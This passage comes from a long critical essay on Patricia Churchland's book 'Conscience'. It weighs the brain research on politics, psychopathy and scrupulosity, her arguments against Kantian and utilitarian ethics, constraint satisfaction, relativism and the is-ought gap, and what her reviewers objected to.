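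The paper's own result is more modest. Its main figure is 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random liberal and a random conservative, the model would correctly tell which was which about 98 percent of the time. But that figure measures how well the model fitted the people whose scans the researchers used to build it. When they built the model from four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, the average score was 0.757. That is clearly better than guessing, but the model would get about one pair in four wrong, even with moderates excluded.

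The study also fits poorly with the usual explanation of why disgust should matter. In the press release, Montague suggested that the responses go back to ancestors who had to avoid contamination and disease. Yet pictures of contamination, the most relevant to that idea, scored 0.548, hardly better than guessing. Nearly all of the predictive power came from pictures of things such as mutilated bodies.

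An earlier experiment found a link with contamination. Smith, Oxley and colleagues (2011), in *Disgust Sensitivity and the Neurophysiology of Left-Right Political Orientations*, measured how much 50 adults in Nebraska sweated when they saw pictures of a man eating worms, an emaciated body and excrement in a toilet. They left out pictures of wounds because earlier research had connected that type of disgust less closely with politics. People who sweated more were somewhat more likely to call themselves conservative (a correlation of 0.29) and to oppose gay marriage (0.44). Sweating was more weakly linked to views on premarital sex and not reliably linked to views on any of the other 14 issues, which included abortion, pornography and gun control. Three researchers worked on both studies, yet the studies point to different kinds of disgust.

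In a 2008 study of 46 people, some of the same researchers had reported that participants with more conservative views on issues such as defence and crime reacted more strongly to threatening pictures and sudden noises. In 2020 the political scientist Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated the study with 202 Americans, following a plan they had registered in advance, and ran further versions with 352 Americans and 81 Dutch people. They found no support for the original conclusion or for the broader claim about disgust.

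Research on brain structure has held up slightly better. Kanai, Feilden and colleagues scanned 90 students in London for *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults* (2011). The more conservative students tended to have a larger right amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, and the more liberal students tended to have a larger anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect errors. None of the students described themselves as very conservative.

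Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, tested both findings on 928 young Dutch adults. They found no link with the anterior cingulate cortex. They did find one with the amygdala, but the correlation was 0.068, compared with 0.23 in the original study. A correlation of 0.068 means that the two measures share less than half of one percent of their variation. The link appeared only when people placed themselves on a scale from socially progressive to socially conservative, and not when the researchers used people's economic identity or their positions on particular issues.

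The 2026 review *The Amygdala and Politics* cites a study of Chinese adults in Singapore that also linked a larger amygdala with right-wing attitudes. So the correlation may well be real, but it is far too small to tell anyone's politics from a brain scan. Even a larger correlation would not show that the brain difference came first, because experience changes brains too. Ahn and colleagues say they did not separate the effects of genes from those of life history.

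Churchland's explanation of moral disagreement requires only that people differ in temperament and experience in ways that affect their judgments. The research on children and twins is better evidence for that than these brain scans are.

### Psychopathy

In a passage quoted by The Agonist, Churchland writes that psychopaths "lack a conscience and act accordingly". They may calmly plan and carry out harm to others when they have nothing to gain, and they feel no remorse or shame afterwards. She told Undark that they make up about 1 percent of the population and cannot form strong attachments to their children, partners or friends.

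Her figure is about right if it refers to people who meet a strict clinical standard. In a 2021 analysis of earlier surveys, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2 percent of adults are psychopaths according to the checklist clinicians most often use. Their average estimate across all the tests researchers used was 4.5 percent.

Churchland argues that psychopaths show what happens when attachment, the first step in learning norms, is missing. Without attachment, disapproval doesn't hurt, so the reward system can do little to instill norms. But clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by looking for a lack of remorse and shallow emotions, so finding weak attachment and a missing conscience together in the people they diagnose doesn't show that one causes the other.

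Psychopaths seem to learn what the norms are. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups judged the dilemmas similarly. This supports Churchland's view that feelings move people to act on their moral judgments, but it counts against any stronger claim that people need those feelings to make the judgments. It also complicates her definition of conscience as a person's judgment of right and wrong, since psychopaths appear to have the judgment and lack only the concern.

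It is still unclear how psychopaths' brains differ from other people's. Churchland told Undark that "the wiring just isn't there", but also that scans show no hole and no consistent difference in the activity of particular areas. She concludes that the fault must lie in networks of neurons too small for a scanner to pick up. That is possible, but so far it is a guess based on the absence of other evidence. Her caution looks wiser than the confidence of other writers, who describe abnormal connections between the amygdala and the front of the brain in nearly all psychopaths. In 2021 Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared studies of brain structure in psychopaths with the reviews that summarise them, and found that the reviews left out a disproportionate number of the negative results, which made the abnormalities seem more consistent than they were.

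### Scrupulosity

Some people have an overly demanding conscience. Churchland treats scrupulosity, in which "moral behavior knows no limits" (quoted in the New York Journal of Books review), as a type of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A scrupulous person may confess the same small fault repeatedly or lie awake wondering whether a harmless remark was a lie. Martin Luther, whose view of conscience Churchland rejects, may have had the condition. As a young monk, he is said to have confessed for hours at a time and exhausted his confessor.

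Scrupulosity supports Churchland's case against treating conscience as an infallible guide. Scrupulous people have strong, persistent moral feelings that are often wrong. Many know that their fears are excessive but still cannot get rid of them. This fits her picture of conscience as a combination of feeling and judgment that works well only when the two are in balance. RealClearBooks' *Is Morality Innate or Learned* (2019) reports that, as with psychopathy, researchers have found it hard to locate a specific abnormality in the brain.

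Churchland also thinks that religious training can make these obsessions worse. Daniel James Sundahl, who reviewed the book for *The University Bookman*, objects that she treats a fervent conscience as an illness. Her point is easier to defend if it concerns only people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Clinics in Egypt and Saudi Arabia have reported religious obsessions in about half or more of their patients with the disorder, a much larger share than in most Western clinics. But the disorder does not seem to be much more common in religious societies, so religion appears to affect what vulnerable people obsess about more than whether they develop obsessions. Therapists usually treat scrupulosity by having patients face their doubts without confessing or asking for reassurance. This often helps, which suggests that even an extreme conscience can change through learning.

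## Moral decisions without universal rules, and what critics said

Churchland thinks philosophers have mostly wasted their time looking for a universal rule that could settle who is right when two people's consciences conflict. She told Carroll that they spent much of the twentieth century searching for an "Ur rule" that would apply to all people in all conditions. She prefers Aristotle, Confucius, Hume and Adam Smith, who in her reading treated rules as rough guides and relied on the dispositions people acquire by growing up in a good community.

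Carroll asked whether a complicated enough rule could cover every case. Churchland answered that people aren't clever enough to write one, though they can recognise an exception when they meet it. Her objection is therefore practical, and it leaves open whether the exceptions have something in common, which many moral philosophers are trying to find out.

### Kant and the utilitarians

Kant's best-known test is whether you could want everyone to act on the principle you are acting on. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, but doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and his trick would stop working. He couldn't want everyone to do it, so Kant concludes that it is wrong.

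Churchland objects that "you cannot get morality out of merely not contradicting yourself", which Nicholas Christakis quotes in his review for *Nature*. A man who never helps anyone could consistently accept a world in which nobody helps him. Kant considered this case and argued that the man could not really want such a world, because he will sometimes need help. But this argument depends on what people need as well as on consistency, which rather supports Churchland. Her objection is weaker against another of Kant's principles, that we must never treat people merely as means. That principle is about the value of persons, and she would have to argue that this value comes from human feeling.

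In *What Makes Us Better*, published in The American Scholar, the moral philosopher Sissela Bok complains that Churchland spends only ten pages on Kantian and utilitarian ethics before concluding that they "look a bit thrashed at this point". Bok points out that Kant listed conscience among the mind's "natural predispositions", which he thought were necessary for morality but not sufficient. He was therefore closer to Churchland than she suggests, and they differ mainly over what else morality needs.

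Churchland objects to a common utilitarian argument, which goes from the fact that each of us seeks our own happiness to the conclusion that each of us should seek everyone's. In a passage that The Agonist quotes, she borrows an analogy from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Everyone should floss their own teeth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should floss everyone else's. Many utilitarians fill this gap with another premise: my happiness doesn't matter more than yours just because it is mine. Churchland also argues that people can't live by that premise.

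Following the philosopher Clark Glymour, Churchland argues that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A paralysed person, for example, has no duty to run. By utilitarian arithmetic, parents should look after twenty unknown orphans even if it means neglecting their own two babies, but Churchland answers that by and large parents could not do it. She calls love for one's family "a colossal neurobiological and psychological fact".

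But parents are physically able to neglect their babies, and some people have sacrificed their families to a cause. Utilitarians can also say that babies do best with people who love them, so parents usually create more happiness by looking after their own. They would still have to tell parents to choose the orphans whenever that would clearly create more happiness. Many people would count that against utilitarianism even if every parent were able to obey.

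In his Agonist review, David Gordon accepts Churchland's point that a morality can demand too much. He adds that this point doesn't depend on her evolutionary account of parental love, since the political philosopher John Rawls made a similar one without it.

### Weighing considerations without a rule

Churchland thinks people make moral decisions by constraint satisfaction, which means finding the option that best fits many competing considerations. In some computer models of this process, compatible considerations strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other until the model settles on one combination.

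A simpler version shows how it might work for the orphans. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Churchland. Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies each consideration, and each consideration is weighted by how much the parents care about it.

| Consideration | Weight | Care only for own babies | Care only for orphans | Care for own babies and find help for orphans |
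|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own babies thrive | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Orphans get help | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parents can keep it up | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **15** | **7** | **16** |

The compromise wins narrowly, with (10 × 0.9) + (6 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.8) = 16. If one of the babies fell ill and needed constant attention, the compromise might score only 0.7 on the first consideration, which would lower its total to 14. The parents would then do better to look after only their own. Their decision would change with the circumstances even though their values stayed the same.

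A utilitarian could use the same table. If every baby counts equally, the first two weights become 2 and 20, and caring only for the orphans scores highest, with 21 points, compared with 15.8 for the compromise and 7 for caring only for the parents' own babies. So constraint satisfaction by itself isn't an argument against utilitarianism, since the disagreement is about the weights. Churchland can explain why parents give their own children so much weight, but that doesn't show that they are right to do so.

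The table also makes moral decisions look more like calculation than Churchland believes they are. According to Prospect, she rejects the idea that anyone could find an algorithm for solving moral problems. She admitted to Carroll that how people reach moral decisions is "really poorly understood" and that calling it constraint satisfaction is not "saying anything very substantive", and she doesn't think researchers are close to explaining it.

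### Are moral choices like other choices?

If making a moral decision means weighing considerations, the brain might do it much as it makes any other decision. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) compared moral choices with simple visual ones. They asked 53 students in Zurich to rate 73 pictures of scenes such as robberies, domestic abuse and sports matches, both for how serious a moral violation each picture showed and for how much of a grey background it covered.

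The students then lay in a brain scanner and saw the pictures in pairs. In some blocks of trials they chose the picture that showed the worse violation, and in others the one that covered more of the background. They had three seconds for each of 320 choices. The researchers made some choices harder by pairing pictures with similar ratings. A moral choice counted as "correct" if the student had earlier rated the chosen picture as worse.

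The same mathematical model fitted both kinds of choice. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence and chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold. The evidence accumulates at a rate proportional to the difference between the pictures, so a pair 28 points apart on the moral scale produces evidence seven times as fast as a pair 4 points apart. Students who needed more evidence for moral choices also tended to need more for visual ones (a correlation of 0.54).

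As the moral choices became harder, activity increased in parts of the prefrontal cortex and at the back of the right temporoparietal junction, an area above the ear that helps people think about what others are thinking. Harder visual choices increased activity in the visual cortex and reduced it in a neighbouring part of the same junction. No region responded significantly to both kinds of difficulty, although slow responses correlated with activity in largely the same regions in both tasks.

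Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain has specialised processes for moral conflict, which evolved because humans live in groups. But their visual task had nothing to do with people, so the difference they found could be between social and non-social thinking in general. They avoided social comparisons, such as judging the gender of faces, because these might also have prompted moral thoughts.

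Their results are compatible with Churchland's view. Moral choices could follow the same steps as other choices while using brain circuits that evolved for social life, and she would expect those circuits to be involved. But the students only compared the seriousness of other people's acts. They never had to trade one value against another, as the parents in Glymour's example do, so the experiment didn't test constraint satisfaction. It also found little activity in the reward areas that are central to Churchland's account, which the researchers suggest is because nobody had to give up anything.

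### Disagreement and relativism

Churchland doesn't expect careful weighing to make people agree. She told Prospect that she had always disliked the assumption that every dilemma has a right answer and that a philosopher will find it. People can't see into the future, their values compete, and they differ in temperament and upbringing. "Very often we have to live with the best we can do," she said. Our inability to see into the future is a reason to think that we often can't know the right answer. To show that sometimes no right answer exists, she needs the stronger claim that some values conflict and nothing determines which should take priority.

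Churchland also thinks conscience often gets things wrong. She told Carroll that people may fail to foresee something, or may be too young, tired or scared to judge well. The best check she can offer is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, which means imagining how a fair-minded observer with no stake in the matter would judge you. This observer need not care equally about everyone's children and could approve of parents who feed their own first, so she can use the idea without accepting utilitarianism.

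But people tend to imagine a spectator who shares their values. A slave owner could have pictured a fair-minded gentleman who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Imagining a spectator is therefore better at exposing selfishness than prejudices shared by a whole community.

Carroll asked whether morality without absolute rules descends into relativism and chaos. Churchland replied that theologians have taught people to think so, and that Confucians and Buddhists "seem to do very well". She had once asked a Buddhist priest, at a lunch during a meeting with the Dalai Lama, what corresponded to the Ten Commandments in Buddhism, and he described a very different way of thinking through moral questions. A psychologist friend in Vancouver had told her that children from long-settled Canadian families tended to answer moral dilemmas by stating a rule, while first-generation Asian children asked for more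 details. She thinks the two groups behave much the same in real life.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of chaos, though the Vancouver story is only an anecdote. Both traditions also have more rules than she suggests. Buddhists have precepts against killing, stealing and lying, and Confucians have long taught detailed codes of conduct. Her answer doesn't refute relativism, the view that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some group, because a society can be peaceful whether or not that view is true.

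Churchland's other statements support a better reply. All humans need attachment, so some practices will hurt people in any culture, and under her definition of conscience, a person can reject the standards of their own group. These points limit how far moral systems can reasonably differ, but they don't determine who is right when a dissenter and the group disagree.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

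Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. Parents everywhere favour their own children, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that people ought to do what comes naturally, which is plainly false.

Churchland accepts the gap but thinks it is a little fuzzy, because biology limits which rules people can follow. Glymour's test shows how this works. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, then people have no duty to follow a rule they can't follow, though being able to follow a rule doesn't show that they should.

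Churchland agreed with Carroll that a moral conclusion needs some input besides facts. She said this input "can come from inside the scientist and his reward system", or from inside anyone else. The reward system explains why people care about one outcome more than another. But a cruel person's reward system also makes him care about outcomes, so she still needs a way to tell which concerns are worth acting on.

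Churchland told Carroll that the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris was convinced that "science endorses utilitarianism", and that she had tried to talk him out of it. Some listeners protested on the podcast's website that Harris does not call himself a utilitarian. In *The Moral Landscape: How Science Can Determine Human Values* (2010), Harris argues that questions about values are really about "the well-being of conscious creatures", and that science can in principle answer them. This is close to utilitarianism, but he means more by well-being than pleasure and doesn't claim to have a formula for adding it up.

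Harris also responds in that book to Churchland's claim that nobody has any idea how to weigh the mild headaches of five million people against the broken legs of two. He answers that such questions may be impossible to settle in practice, but that this doesn't show morality depends on anything except consequences.

Churchland's summary of Harris is too simple, but her main objection to him is sound. Science can show what increases well-being, but it can't show that well-being is all that matters. Harris compares morality to medicine, which counts as a science even though no experiment can prove that health is good. That is a good defence of studying well-being scientifically, but it means he too starts from a value that doesn't come from science.

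### The reviews

Christakis, a sociologist and physician who has written about the evolutionary origins of society, called the book "illuminating, entertaining and wise". He agreed with Churchland about Kantians and utilitarians, and thought the limitations of her account were mostly those of the science. Kirkus (2019) found the book "thoughtful, accessible, and enlightening", and Library Journal highly recommended it.

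Other reviewers thought better science would not fix the problem. In a *New York Times* review excerpted on Book Marks, Olivia Goldhill calls *Conscience* a "strikingly unphilosophical philosophy book". She says that three quarters of it is about scientific findings and that Churchland never properly explores when, or even whether, people should rely on their moral intuitions.

Churchland could answer with the practical advice in her last chapter. According to the New York Journal of Books, she recommends imitating people we admire, building habits such as kindness and patience, and avoiding self-deceit and certitude. Her remarks to Carroll also suggest distrusting an intuition when, for example, you are frightened, exhausted or new to the situation. The advice is useful, but Goldhill is right that it isn't a general answer. Churchland would probably say nobody has one. Goldhill is less fair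 when she says Churchland wants neuroscience to replace traditional ethics, since Churchland denies that science can choose between moral theories.

Andrew Stark made a more basic objection in the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Cleary's Viewpoint's *A Quixotic Task* (2019). He argued that if moral acts differ from immoral ones only in releasing pleasurable brain chemicals, then nothing really distinguishes good from bad. In a review excerpted on Book Marks, the reviewer, probably also Stark, adds that we don't explain the value of a Monet by the oxytocin it generates. Churchland could reply that she uses brain chemistry to explain why people care about being good, not to define goodness. If she defined goodness by brain chemistry, a conscience that felt right could never be wrong, and she insists that it can be.

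Daniel James Sundahl, the reviewer who objected to Churchland's treatment of scrupulosity, thinks morality needs a metaphysical foundation. He writes that her neurophilosophy is "without art, without metaphysics, and without a guide to morals". Her best reply is the point she makes against Luther, that believers' consciences conflict too. Sundahl also observes that the philosophers she dismisses were trying to persuade people, just as she is. She could accept this, because she thinks people should reason about morality and denies only that reason is enough.

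Gordon is her most detailed critic. He accuses her of caricaturing the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas by suggesting that Aquinas left people to learn through God's grace whether "Thou shalt not kill" covers animals or condemned criminals. Gordon is right about this, because Aquinas discussed both questions at length and gave his reasons.

Gordon mainly argues that people can examine an instinct and decide whether to follow it. An evolutionary account of how humans became able to think would not establish what counts as correct reasoning, and he believes the same is true of morality. He points out that Churchland herself relies on logic in the flossing analogy. Going by her other statements, she could agree that people judge their instincts and can use logic to expose bad arguments, but she would add that people resist an instinct because they care about something else more. On this view,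 they can use logic to see that their values conflict, but not to decide which to give up.

Gordon also says that Churchland misreads the philosopher Thomas Nagel. She quotes him as saying that human reasoning can follow "independent norms" that evolution did not significantly shape. She is "incredulous", and takes the passage to mean that moral rules are universal truths like 2 + 2 = 4. Gordon replies, correctly, that the passage says only that we can ask whether to be guided by our instincts. The wording appears to come from an encyclopedia article by William FitzPatrick that credits the idea to Nagel. In Churchland's defence, Nagel does argue elsewhere that some moral reasons are objective. She could also fairly ask where the independent norms come from, if neither evolution nor culture supplies them.

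Gordon's last objection is the hardest for Churchland to answer. Hostility to outsiders evolved too, he says, yet she condemns the American policy of separating Honduran families at the border. If both sympathy and hostility are part of human nature, why should we act on sympathy rather than hostility? She could say she never claimed that whatever evolved is good, and that an impartial spectator who saw the children's distress would condemn the policy. But a spectator imagined by someone hostile to immigrants might not condemn it. Churchland can still try to change that person's mind by describing what happens to the families or pointing out how much he loves his own children. If he understands all of it and still doesn't care, she can explain how he came to be that way, but her theory gives her no further argument that he is wrong.
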